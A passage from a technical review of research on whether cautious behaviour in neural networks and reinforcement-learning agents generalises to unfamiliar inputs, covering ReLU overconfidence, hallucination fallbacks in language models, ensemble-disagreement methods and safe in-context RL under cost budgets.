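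*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a proof that points the other way. It concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes its outputs by a linear formula in each. The outermost regions go on forever. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one of these regions, where the gaps between the categories' scores keep growing. With two categories, a lead of 1 translates into 73% confidence and a lead of 10 into 99.995%. Under a very mild condition, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Letting the network reject low-confidence inputs doesn't help, because its confidence on these inputs is high.

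The proof applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it doesn't apply directly to images, though Hein and colleagues still found noise images that produced high confidence. The proof may be more relevant to an agent that receives its last reward as a plain number. If every reward in training was +1 or −1, a reward of −100 is a familiar input made a hundred times larger, which could strengthen the signal instead of weakening it.

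Newer kinds of network can also diverge. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested a network with GELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU, and its outputs diverged on both sides of the training data. In their view, networks drift towards a constant in some situations and diverge in others. They add that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a wild output because people are less likely to suspect it.

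Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's features to a standard size, does limit the outputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, even one such layer keeps the average output within a finite bound for any training set. Without it, some training sets lead to average outputs that grow without limit. In the paper's tests on small real networks, those without the layer continued whatever trend they had reached at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. But a bounded output isn't necessarily a cautious one, since a network could level off at a high predicted reward for pulling the lever.

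### What language models fall back on

Language models have a similar fallback, but a smaller part of their training determines it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on quiz questions, some of which needed facts it had not learned in pretraining. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answers to those unfamiliar questions, but it can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer they tend to have. It should then guess that kind of answer for unfamiliar questions at test time.

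In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, while the correct answers to familiar ones were spread evenly over A to D. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers approached an even split between B and C. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, the model's answers no longer depended on how familiar the question was. So it matters which training questions have the cautious answer, as well as how many do.

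Reinforcement learning had the same effect. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, the models guessed more often as questions became less familiar, and when abstaining scored 0, they abstained more often. The team also trained reward models, which score the answers of other models during training, to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. Mistaken scores then did less harm when the team used these reward models to train other models to write accurate biographies and plot summaries.

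These tests used unfamiliar facts but a familiar task, because the training and test questions came from the same source. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides some evidence of transfer between kinds of question. Standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's rate of refusing unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable maths problems largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to other kinds of maths and to factual questions. A fallback could explain this, since refusing had become the best response to problems the model couldn't solve. But Shi and colleagues think the model used extra computation to reason about what it doesn't know, which would be a more general ability than a fixed fallback.

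A fallback can help only when the input registers as unfamiliar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of factual error. In the first, a model invents a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about. In the second, it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. In Llama 3, the internal features for subjects behind the first kind of error were slightly weaker than those behind correct answers, by about 5% in the middle layers. This resembles the fading features in image networks, though the effect is much smaller. For the second kind, the features were about as strong as for correct answers. After training to refuse, models reached a refusal rate of 82% on the first kind of error but only 33% on the second, even though each kind was trained for separately.

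The trap lever, which produces twenty wins before it does serious harm, is like the second kind of error. Nothing about it looks strange until the harm is done, so an agent has no reason to fall back on anything.

### Agents that act more than once

Kang and colleagues (2023) tested only single decisions and left multi-step problems to later work. In those problems, it is harder to find a constant response that is always safe, because the same action can be safe at one moment and harmful at the next. A driving agent trained mostly on open roads might fall back on holding its speed, which would be dangerous in front of an unfamiliar obstacle.

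An earlier paper, *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020), suggests treating unusually random choices by an agent as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar, since training usually makes choices more definite in familiar situations. It also notes that the ranges of randomness in familiar and unfamiliar situations will probably overlap. Another approach, which the next section covers, is to look for disagreement among several networks.

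*XQCfD* (2026) builds a fallback into the network. Its agent first imitates demonstrations, then improves by reinforcement learning. Ordinary networks can behave in any way outside the demonstrations, so the method uses features that make the agent choose evenly among all actions there. This is meant to encourage exploration, which is close to the opposite of caution. In principle, a designer could use the same features to make the agent return to a safe action, provided that a single action is safe in every unfamiliar state.

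Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, studied a network closer to the meta-trained agent, although it only makes predictions. TabPFN is a transformer meta-trained on many artificial datasets, and it learns a new dataset from examples in its context. The researchers gave it 31 points with inputs between −1 and 1, then asked for predictions as far out as −4.5 and 4.5. Outside the range of the examples, its predictions stayed near the last value it had seen, whereas those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method with an explicit prior, quickly returned to the prior average of zero.

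TabPFN did become less certain away from its examples. When the points followed a straight line, the average width of its 95% intervals grew from 0.39 among the examples to 5.9 beyond them. The wider intervals contained 98% of new values, compared with 72% for the Gaussian process. On a curve that kept getting steeper, TabPFN's intervals contained 68% of new values and the Gaussian process's contained 8%. However, these inputs were unfamiliar only compared with the examples in the context. Meta-training may have included many similar gaps, so the wide intervals could reflect a learned prior rather than fading features. An expected-reward agent also ignores the width of the intervals, so it would still try an unfamiliar option if the most similar ones had given high rewards.

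## Does caution triggered by disagreement among models carry over to new inputs?

A single network's output often doesn't show whether it is reliable. Comparing an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data, can help because the networks agree where the data determined the answer and tend to extrapolate differently elsewhere. A designer can therefore make an agent hold back whenever the ensemble disagrees. Two teams have built such agents, and in both cases the caution carried over to inputs that were not in the training data. But these inputs were similar to the training inputs, and later work shows that networks can also agree about things that none of them has learned.

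### Tilting outcomes against the agent

Grau-Moya and colleagues changed meta-training in two ways. The first makes an agent averse to risk without using an ensemble. Each time the agent acts in training, the program draws several outcomes from the true probabilities and picks one at random, weighted according to how highly the agent currently values each. With enough draws, this amounts to the exponential reweighting described earlier for entropic measures of risk, with a setting β in place of −λ. If β is negative, the outcomes the agent values most become rarer, as if an opponent were anticipating its plans and working against them. With β = −1, a good lever would win only 35% of the time in training instead of 80%.

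The agent learns a plain average of tilted outcomes, so for small β it values an action at roughly the mean plus β times the variance. In the experiments, agents trained with β = −1 mostly preferred an urn of marbles that all paid 0 to an urn with a mix of gains and losses, and agents trained with a higher β took more risks. The method works, but the risky urns held the same three colours in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of caution transfers to anything new.

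### Twenty agents and a second policy

The second method deals with ambiguity. An agent chooses between two urns of ten marbles each. A marble drawn at random from the chosen urn gives a reward of +1 if it is green, −1 if red and 0 if white. In the simplest version, the agent sees the contents of both urns and chooses once.

Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained twenty agents, each with different initial weights, on urns that contained only red, green and white marbles. They then froze this ensemble and trained a second policy on top of it. For each urn, the second policy's only inputs are the average of the ensemble's twenty value estimates and a measure of their spread. During the second policy's training, some urns also contained blue marbles, which the ensemble had not been trained on, and the researchers set the reward for blue marbles. In the test, one urn held ten white marbles and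 the other held a mix of red, green and yellow. Neither the ensemble nor the second policy had been trained on urns with yellow marbles.

The ensemble's estimates spread out more as the number of yellow marbles grew, while their average rose with green marbles and fell with red ones. If blue marbles had carried a penalty, the agent chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles in the other urn grew. More yellow marbles made it choose the white urn less often if blue marbles had carried a positive reward. The team trained five agents for each setting and tested them on all 66 possible mixes. The pattern also appeared in a version with 20 draws, in which the agents saw only the marbles they drew.

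So disagreement only marks a situation as strange, and the rewards in training determine whether the agent responds with caution. The second policy is an ordinary expected-reward agent, but its learned prior is about disagreement instead of colours, so what it learns from blue urns can apply to yellow ones. Yellow urns lie outside the support of the training tasks, but their averages and spreads are much like those of blue urns, which lie inside it.

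The urns also make disagreement very likely. When the agents see an urn's contents, each colour has its own inputs, which stay at zero unless a marble of that colour is present. The yellow inputs were zero throughout training, so ordinary weight updates would have left their weights at their random initial values. Each of the twenty agents therefore had a different random response to its first yellow marble. A new object made up of familiar features would not guarantee such different responses.

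### How the second policy can bypass the ensemble

A designer might want to show the second policy the marbles as well, so that it can adapt its response to the situation. Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that the policy might then ignore the ensemble. Blue marbles are the only unfamiliar objects in training, so a policy that avoids blue gets the same reward as one that avoids whatever the ensemble disagrees about. Only the policy that relies on disagreement would respond correctly to yellow ones. As with the red levers, a network can learn a surface cue instead of the general lesson.

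Even the ensemble's raw estimates can reveal the colour, because the frozen networks respond to blue marbles in a characteristic way that the second policy could learn to recognise. With two urns and twenty networks, the policy would receive 40 numbers. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore pass on only the average and spread for each urn. These four numbers can carry much less information about colour.

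This limits the second policy, because if the ensemble disagrees equally about every action, the averages and spreads may not show which action is the safe default in that situation. For example, stopping might be safe in a car park but not on a railway crossing. Grau-Moya and colleagues leave open how to make the response depend on the situation without allowing the bypass.

In the last experiment, which did not use the fix, an agent walked around a room with 20 marbles, seeing two tiles in each direction. It received +1 for each green marble it collected and −1 for each red one. The second policy received the ensemble's raw estimates and also trained on blue marbles, which were worth either +1 or −1. The test added grey marbles that no network had seen. Averaged over 200 starting layouts, agents that had found blue marbles to be worth +1 picked up more grey marbles than agents that had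 found them to be worth −1. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer green marbles, since they had to walk around both red and grey ones.

Raw estimates therefore don't always lead to a bypass. But grey marbles, like yellow ones, were only familiar objects in a new colour. The second policy responded to unusual averages as well as to spread, so it didn't rely on disagreement alone.

### Judging a plan by its worst reviewers

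Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on pictures of digits only, to predict the reward of each action in the digit game described at the beginning, where an eleventh action, "ask for help", always gives a reward of 0.25. They then applied a pessimistic decision rule called *k*-of-*N*. The rule repeatedly draws *N* networks, keeps the *k* that predict the lowest reward for the agent's current policy, and adjusts the policy to raise the average of those *k* predictions. The most cautious version they tested was 1-of-20, while 10-of-10 averages all the networks drawn. As *N* grows with *k*/*N* held fixed, the quantity the rule maximizes approaches CVaR, the average over the worst share of cases.

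Suppose half the networks predict a reward of 0.9 for calling an ankle boot a seven, and half predict 0.1. The average is 0.5, which is higher than the 0.25 reward for asking for help, so an averaging agent guesses. Almost every draw of twenty networks includes at least one that predicts 0.1, so the 1-of-20 agent asks for help. Even if only one network in ten predicted 0.1, 88% of draws would include at least one.

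The agent was not told that the eleventh action was safe. Because that action's reward was the same for every training picture, a network could fit it by shrinking the relevant weights towards zero and setting the bias to 0.25. The networks then agree about this action whatever the picture shows, but disagree about the other ten when the picture is unfamiliar.

The researchers tested this on pictures of clothing and handwritten letters. They either worked out a separate policy for each picture or optimised one policy over the whole set. The table shows how often the agent asked for help.

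| Agent | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-20, each picture separately | 89% | 68% |
| 1-of-20, all pictures together | 29% | 6% |
| Ordinary single networks, on average | about 2% | about 1% |

On familiar digits, the cautious policies still chose the right answer at least about 97% of the time and rarely asked for help. When the 1-of-20 agent failed to ask for help with a single letter, it was usually a letter that resembles a digit, such as o or s. The October 2025 version of the paper gives the same main figures for the unfamiliar pictures.

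The agent asks for help less often in the second row because the rule picks its worst networks once for the whole set. A network that predicts low rewards for one boot may predict high rewards for the next, so much of the pessimism averages out. If a network's errors were independent from picture to picture, the worst of twenty would typically be about 1.9 standard deviations below average on one picture. Averaged over 10,000 pictures, the gap would be a hundred times smaller. Real errors are partly shared across pictures, so some caution remains. Under this rule, an agent that decides how to respond when it meets a strange situation can therefore be more cautious than one that chooses a single policy for many such situations in advance.

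### When the safe option is unfamiliar too

The method failed when the networks had too little data. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained new ensembles on 1%, 10% or all of the digits. With 1%, or 600 pictures, a more pessimistic rule did not make the agent more cautious on unfamiliar pictures. The reward for asking for help is always about the same, but the networks had too little data to predict it consistently, so the rule had no reliable option to choose. With 10% of the data, pessimism again led to caution, and the link was even stronger than with the full set.

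A designer would not have noticed this failure from the agent's performance on digits, because an agent can do well on a familiar task yet lack a reliable safe option for unfamiliar ones. In the first version of the paper, policies optimised over all pictures still named about 96% of the test digits correctly when the networks had trained on only 1% of the data.

### Could a fixed fallback explain the result?

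Asking for help is also the best constant answer in the digit game, so part of this caution could come from single networks drifting towards fixed outputs. Another of the team's experiments makes that explanation less likely. There are ten actions, numbered 0 to 9, and no option to ask for help. Choosing action *a* pays *a* + 1 if the picture shows that digit, and costs (*a* + 2)/9 otherwise. An agent that always chooses the same action therefore earns

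$$0.1(a+1) - 0.9 \times \frac{a+2}{9} = -0.1$$

on average, whichever action it picks. All ten actions are equally good as constant answers, so a drift towards the best constant gives no reason to prefer one. But on both clothing and letters, the more pessimistic policies chose lower-numbered actions, where mistakes cost less.

The researchers then added an "ask for help" action that gives a reward of 1/20 when a signal shows that help is available and −11/9 when it doesn't. On unfamiliar pictures, cautious policies asked for help much more often than the others when it was available, and never asked when it wasn't, choosing low-numbered actions instead. So the method can find a cautious action that suits the situation, at least when policies have learned what the signal means during training.

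The driving task requires planning over several steps. A car earns 1 point for each space it moves forward, loses 2 points for each space in a ditch, and loses twice its speed in points if it hits an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road. Ordinary agents nearly always drove at full speed. The more pessimistic agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds.

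The training data didn't show whether obstacles are harmful everywhere or only in ditches, and different networks had learned different answers. Suppose a quarter of them predict that an obstacle on the road does harm. If they are right, driving over one at a speed of 3 earns 3 for the distance and loses 6 for the collision, a total of −3. The average prediction across all the networks is 3 − 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so an agent that uses the average drives on, while one that uses the worst prediction slows down. It slows down because it has had bad experiences with obstacles, and some networks generalize from these to the road. If it had never met a harmful obstacle, even the most pessimistic network might have predicted no loss.

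### Two sources of pessimism, and what neither experiment tested

In both studies, caution carried over to new inputs through a signal of novelty, but the pessimism came from different sources. In the urn study, agents learned it from the training rewards, and the same process made them bold when blue marbles gave high rewards. A designer who relies on rewards therefore has to find unfamiliar training examples that represent the unfamiliar things the agent will later meet. In the digit and car experiments, the pessimism came from a decision rule that the designers chose. They needed no examples of unfamiliar things that turn out badly, but they had to choose how pessimistic to make the rule.

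The changes between training and testing were small. A yellow marble still came out of an urn, a picture of a boot appeared in the same frame as a digit, and the car had the same controls. The actions also kept their meanings. Neither study moved an agent from one kind of task to another, such as from levers to doors.

The studies provide little evidence about how long the caution lasts. Mohammedalamen and colleagues gave their agents no feedback on the new pictures, so the agents had no evidence that could have overcome their caution. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran episodes of 20 draws, but they compared different rewards only for blue marbles. They expect ambiguity to turn into risk as an agent learns, which would make the ensemble's members agree and the caution fade. But the ensemble's weights were frozen, so its members could learn about yellow marbles only through their memories, and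 they had never been trained to do this. Their disagreement might persist after a hundred harmless yellow marbles, or disappear after a few without good reason.

The *k*-of-*N* method needs many networks and assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about rewards. The implementation also has to evaluate each policy exactly. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggested approximations for larger problems but did not test them.

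### New plants for a watering robot

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, applied the rule to a simulated robot that waters plants in a room and sees its rewards only in the left half. In one experiment, the right half also contained cacti, which the robot was penalized for watering, but it never saw that penalty in training. An agent with a single reward model watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants.

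In a second experiment, the robot could see the consequences of watering both plants and cacti in the left half, while the right half also held five new kinds of plant. With a single reward model, the robot watered one of these new kinds about 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants in the left half. The 4.0 figure varied a lot between runs. With an ensemble of 500 reward models and the 1-of-10 rule, the robot watered this new kind about a fifth as often and ordinary plants somewhat more often. So caution reduced the risky action but didn't eliminate it, and the robot kept doing useful work.

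A simple calculation shows why networks may agree about a plant they have never seen. The simulation describes each plant by three features that are either on or off. Ordinary plants have the first two, cacti have the last two, and the new kind that the robot kept watering has only the first. Suppose each network predicts the reward for watering by adding up one number per feature and a constant. It has to predict +1 for a dry plant, −1 for a cactus and −0.2 for bare floor. If the number for the second feature is *t*, its prediction for the new plant is

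$$1 - t.$$

The data do not determine *t*, but any network with *t* below 1 predicts a gain from watering. Training often favours small weights, and the solution with the smallest squared weights has *t* ≈ 0.13 and predicts +0.87. The models in an ensemble could therefore nearly all agree without any evidence about this plant. Real networks are more complicated, but this solution also predicts less than +0.1 for each of the other four new kinds, which the single model rarely or never watered.

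### When the members agree and are wrong

*OOD-RL-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, notes that ensembles often disagree more where training data were sparse or the world has changed. *ODP-Bench (2025)* tested whether agreement among image classifiers predicts their accuracy under new conditions. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.926 on one shifted dataset and 0.979 on another, even though the models' confidence had become unreliable on both. But these correlations concern accuracy over whole datasets, and a cautious agent needs warnings about individual inputs.

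An ensemble never directly compares a new input with its training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates (2026)*, on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, therefore concludes that researchers have to check whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. One way is to count how often pairs of members give the same wrong answer, which *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers (2025)* calls average wrong agreement. In its worked example, five models classify three pictures, which makes 30 pairwise comparisons. In 12 of them, both models give the same wrong answer, so a caution signal based on disagreement would miss those cases.

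*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that the problem is especially serious for meta-trained networks. If training determines a single best predictor and all members of the ensemble reach it, they no longer disagree, however much they still have to learn about the task. In Young's experiments, disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

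For example, if one lever in ten is good, every fully trained member of the ensemble gives a lever a 31% chance of being good after one win. The members agree perfectly, even though one win isn't enough to tell whether the lever is good. Disagreement among such agents can therefore at best show that a situation lies outside their training, and it can't show that they are missing information in a familiar kind of situation.

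For the same reason, an ensemble trained on the original levers would not protect an agent from the trap lever. Every well-trained member would have learned from the same tasks to favour pulling after twenty wins, so adding members wouldn't help.

Young also analyses the opposite case, in which the training data leave many solutions open. In a simple model, the disagreement among ensemble members then depends on how much of an input lies in directions the data did not cover, multiplied by the scale of the initial weights. This fits the yellow marbles. But doubling the initial weights also doubles the disagreement, even though the marbles are no more dangerous. A threshold for caution that suits one ensemble may therefore be wrong for another.

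Larger models may not make better ensembles. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles (2024)* showed that if each member is itself an ensemble, disagreement between members vanishes as these inner ensembles grow. If large networks behave like ensembles internally, they may agree more with each other for the same reason.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the effect in language models. They split a typical member's avoidable error into two parts:

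$$\bar{L} - E = (\bar{L} - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E).$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and *E* is the lowest loss any model could achieve. Disagreement reveals the first bracket but not the second, which is the error that remains after the members pool their predictions.

The visible and hidden parts of the error both shrink as models grow, but the hidden part shrinks faster, so disagreement reveals a growing share of the error that remains. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the visible part by about 31% and the hidden part by about 42%. One family also showed more disagreement on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text, which is what a novelty signal should do. These results concern predicting the next piece of text, not choosing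 between a safe option and a risky one.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree less the more of their training they share. Because language models are so expensive to train, a designer may want to build an ensemble by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model. The copies will share most of what they learned in pretraining, including any tendency to misjudge an unfamiliar option as safe. An agent that becomes cautious only when the copies disagree will get no warning about that option.

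## Do agents trained to respect safety limits keep to them in new environments?

In the work discussed so far, harm has only meant low reward. A designer can also record harm separately, as a cost, and limit how much cost an agent may accumulate. Several teams have trained agents under such limits and then moved them to new environments. The agents mostly learned to reduce their costs there, but they often exceeded the limit first, and all the hazards were of kinds they had met in training.

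### A reward, a cost and a budget

In this set-up, each action brings a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 for stepping on an obstacle. The agent makes *K* attempts at the same task with fixed weights and remembers all of them. (The papers call each attempt an episode, while here the whole series counts as one episode.) If *G<sub>k</sub>* and *C<sub>k</sub>* are the total reward and cost of attempt *k*, and δ is the budget, the aim is

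$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The limit applies to the average cost across attempts. With a budget of 5, an agent may incur a cost of 5 in every attempt, or 500 in one attempt out of a hundred and none in the rest.

Training usually enforces the limit with a penalty of λ for each unit of damage. Suppose a bad lever also does 1 unit of damage whenever the agent pulls it. With λ = 1, this works like the higher stakes described earlier. If one lever in ten is good, the agent requires three net wins instead of two, and its caution still fades.

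### Obstacles the agent can't see

The first method for this setting comes from Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Each round of training draws an environment and a budget at random and lets the agent make a series of attempts. At every step the network sees how much of the budget remains, and the budget starts afresh with each attempt. The policy learns to maximise

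$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C_k] - \delta\big).$$

An attempt within the safety limit adds nothing to the penalty, so it can't offset one that exceeds the limit, and the agent gains nothing by being more careful than the limit requires. The penalty weight λ rises while any attempt exceeds the limit and falls when all of them are under it. Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure converges, it converges to a policy that is optimal within the limit. They don't prove that it converges, and the result gives no guarantee for environments unlike those in training.

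In the simplest test, the agent starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and senses only its own position. One square holds a goal worth 1, and 25 squares hold obstacles that carry a penalty of 1 each time the agent steps on them. The agent gets 50 attempts of up to 30 steps each. In two similar tasks, a simulated robot has to find a goal among hazards it can't sense. In two others, a simulated cheetah or ant runs under a hidden speed limit.

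In the grid and the two navigation tasks, most goals and obstacles were near the centre during training and near the edge during the test. In the running tasks, only the speed limit changed, to new values that lay among the training ones, and Moeini and colleagues don't count these tasks as out of distribution. None of the tests introduced a new kind of hazard.

Every test layout was possible in training, but rare. An obstacle's chance of landing on a square at distance *d* from the centre was proportional to *e*<sup>−0.5*d*</sup> in training and *e*<sup>0.5*d*</sup> in the test. An obstacle was therefore about a tenth as likely to land in a corner as on a square next to the centre in training, and about ten times as likely in the test. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely, but only in the limit where this constant, here 0.5, grows without bound.

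The share of dangerous squares also stayed the same, at about 31%. An agent that carried this figure over from training would be right about the average danger of an unknown square and wrong only about where the dangers are. The test therefore can't show what happens to a prior that exaggerates the danger.

In all five tasks, the agent's reward rose and its cost fell over the attempts. Moeini and colleagues compared their agent with a network that imitated the learning histories of a standard safe learning algorithm, and with two methods that update their weights on each new task. The imitator did fairly well on the grid, but its costs didn't fall in the navigation tasks, and they rose in the ant task. Neither of the other two methods learned to act safely while earning high rewards, although one earned good rewards in the running tasks without reducing its violations. The published curves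 cover only the test tasks, so they don't show whether the agents were less careful there than on familiar layouts.

The new agent also earned more in every task when it had a larger budget, and even the attempt that used the most budget in a series usually stayed within the limit. In the grid and navigation tasks, the test budgets were within the range used in training.

The network learned this response in training, and nothing checks it in a new environment. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on each action. An ensemble predicts the action's future cost, and the check uses the highest prediction. If that exceeds the remaining budget by *x*, the check multiplies the action's weight by *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. With 2 units left, an action with a predicted cost of 5 keeps only about 5% of its weight. After a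 short period of experience, this raised reward in four of the five tasks, with average costs equal or lower in all five. The remaining violations came mostly at budgets near zero, where they are hard to avoid because an agent that can find obstacles only by stepping on them has to stand still to be sure of incurring no cost.

### Imitating a careful learner

Imitation had failed in several of these tasks, perhaps because the imitated algorithm never demonstrated how to search carefully or act on a small budget. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) designed a better algorithm to imitate. It searches for the goal or the speed limit, exploring more when it has more budget left, then uses what it finds while staying within the budget. A transformer learns to predict this algorithm's actions from the history, the remaining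 budget and a target reward. The algorithm has access only to information that the transformer will also have.

They also tested an addition called A-Lag, which puts an explicit price on cost during the test. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and A-Lag multiplies the action's probability by *e*<sup>−λĉ</sup>. The price λ starts at zero. After each attempt it changes by

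$$\eta\,\frac{C_k - \delta}{B_{\max}},$$

where *B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest budget used in training and η sets the speed of adjustment. A lower and an upper bound keep λ in range. In the grid task, where η is 1 and *B*<sub>max</sub> is 15, an attempt that costs 8 on a budget of 5 raises the price by 0.2.

The tests again moved goals and obstacles from the centre to the edge, or used new speed limits from the same range as before. Each table cell gives the plain imitator's result first, then A-Lag's.

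| Task | Change in the test | Final reward | Cost per attempt | Attempts over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Layout | 0.89, 0.83 | 3.9, 3.5 | 23%, 18% |
| Point robot | Layout | 0.17, 0.16 | 10.0, 9.7 | 14%, 14% |
| Car robot | Layout | 0.49, 0.46 | 14.8, 11.8 | 21%, 16% |
| Cheetah | Parameter | 207, 219 | 3.7, 3.6 | 12%, 16% |
| Ant | Parameter | 351, 286 | 5.6, 4.1 | 36%, 18% |

A-Lag lowered the average cost in every task, but it usually lowered the reward too. Its cost advantage depended on the training data. When Kwon and colleagues halved the number of histories and varied the mix of strong and weak teachers, A-Lag had the lower cost in only 16 of 25 combinations.

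The teacher's record on the training tasks is the closest available comparison with the training range. On the grid, the teacher went over budget in about 5% of attempts, while the plain imitator did so in 23% on the new layouts. In the ant task, the teacher went over budget in 7% to 13% of attempts, depending on its skill, and the imitator in 36%. In the other three tasks, the imitator's rate was within the range of its teachers. Some of the gap must come from imperfect imitation. The size of the change doesn't explain the pattern, because the ant faced only new speed limits, a milder change than the new layouts, and still went over budget most often.

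Average cost can hide rare but large violations. In the ant task, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as the plain imitator, but by about 12 units each time instead of 6, so the average excess was the same. An agent can also have a low violation rate because it is bad at the task. Another sequence model that Kwon and colleagues tested went over budget in only 11% of attempts on the grid, the lowest rate of the three methods, but it almost never found the goal. A designer who looked only at costs could mistake it for the most cautious agent.

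The model also takes the safety budget as an input, and training covers only a limited range of budgets. When every training history began with the largest budget, the model saw small budgets only after the teacher had used part of the initial one. On the grid, training on varied starting budgets instead cut the violation rate by 8.5 percentage points for the plain imitator and 9.7 for A-Lag. In the other tasks, some safety costs rose and others fell.

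### Before the first cost

An agent could keep its costs low in a new environment in two ways. It could use its memory of past costs to avoid the places where it incurred them, or it could be cautious in unfamiliar places from the start. Only the second is caution carried over from training. If costs fall from one attempt to the next, that is evidence that the agent is using its memory, because caution from training should be at full strength from the first step. Testing whether the agent also carried over some caution requires looking at its behavior before it incurs its first cost.

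The imitation results mostly suggest that the agent becomes cautious by reading the costs it has already incurred. In all five tasks, A-Lag violated the cost limit less often after the first attempt, and the average amount by which it exceeded the limit also fell. The penalty on cost is zero during the first attempt, so these drops show how much the agent gained from having incurred costs.

The teacher's design also supports this conclusion. In the navigation tasks, its route planning penalizes only ground with a recorded cost, so it avoids a hazard only after incurring a cost there. A student that copied it perfectly would show no wariness of unknown ground. The teacher is more careful in the running tasks, where it starts slowly and raises its speed in small steps. On the grid, it tries something new at every step with a starting budget of 15, but only about every two and a half steps with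 a budget of 1. A student could learn to be cautious when its budget is small and do so before incurring any cost, but it would be responding to the budget rather than to how unfamiliar the room is.

The agents of Moeini and colleagues are harder to interpret. If the attempt with the highest cost in a series stays within budget, so does the first, which could mean that the agent was careful from the start. But the agent could also have moved without caution until it had used most of its budget and then stopped. With obstacles on 31% of the squares, an agent with a budget of 3 can enter about ten new squares on average. Comparing how many new squares it enters before its first cost with the number for an agent trained without costs would help distinguish the two explanations, but neither paper reports this. Even that measure would be crude, because the obstacles are invisible and an agent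 can only be cautious about them by moving less.

An earlier experiment gives clearer evidence of caution before any harm. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble to predict outcomes, including catastrophes, in varied simulated environments. In a new environment, their agent chose plans by predicted reward minus a penalty for predicted catastrophes. Unlike the agents above, it kept updating its weights.

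The tests used parameters well outside the training range. Cars were 0.05 to 0.1 wide in training and up to 0.2 wide in the test, and the poles that a cart had to balance were 0.4 to 0.8 long in training and up to 2.5 long in the test. In both tasks, at the most extreme setting, the cautious agent earned more reward in its first attempt than an agent that used the same kind of model but planned for reward alone. A catastrophe ended the attempt, so the cautious agent can't have gained this advantage by learning from catastrophes in the new environment.

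With the same model weights, the cautious planner drove more slowly and took wider turns, which leaves room for a wider car. But with poles of 1.5 or longer, nearly every method failed in almost every attempt, and the cautious agent only delayed failure. In a fourth task, where a running robot's disabled joint differed from those in training, the cautious agent at first did no better than two of the others and outperformed them only later.

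The test again used a hazard familiar from training, the edge of the road, and changed only the width of the car. The caution also came from a planning rule that the designers added, so the result doesn't show that meta-training alone would have produced it.

### A guarantee from the first step

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that their agent will be safe from the start, at least on new tasks from the training family. To do this, they use simulation to learn a collection of policies, each nearly optimal for some training task, and a single policy that satisfies the safety limit on all the training tasks with some margin.

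In a new task, the agent begins with the safe policy. It then mixes in a promising candidate from the collection, rarely at first and more often as the results match the predictions from training. If they don't match, it drops the candidate and tries the next. With high probability, every mixture it uses satisfies the limit, and the agent ends up close to the best safe policy for the task.

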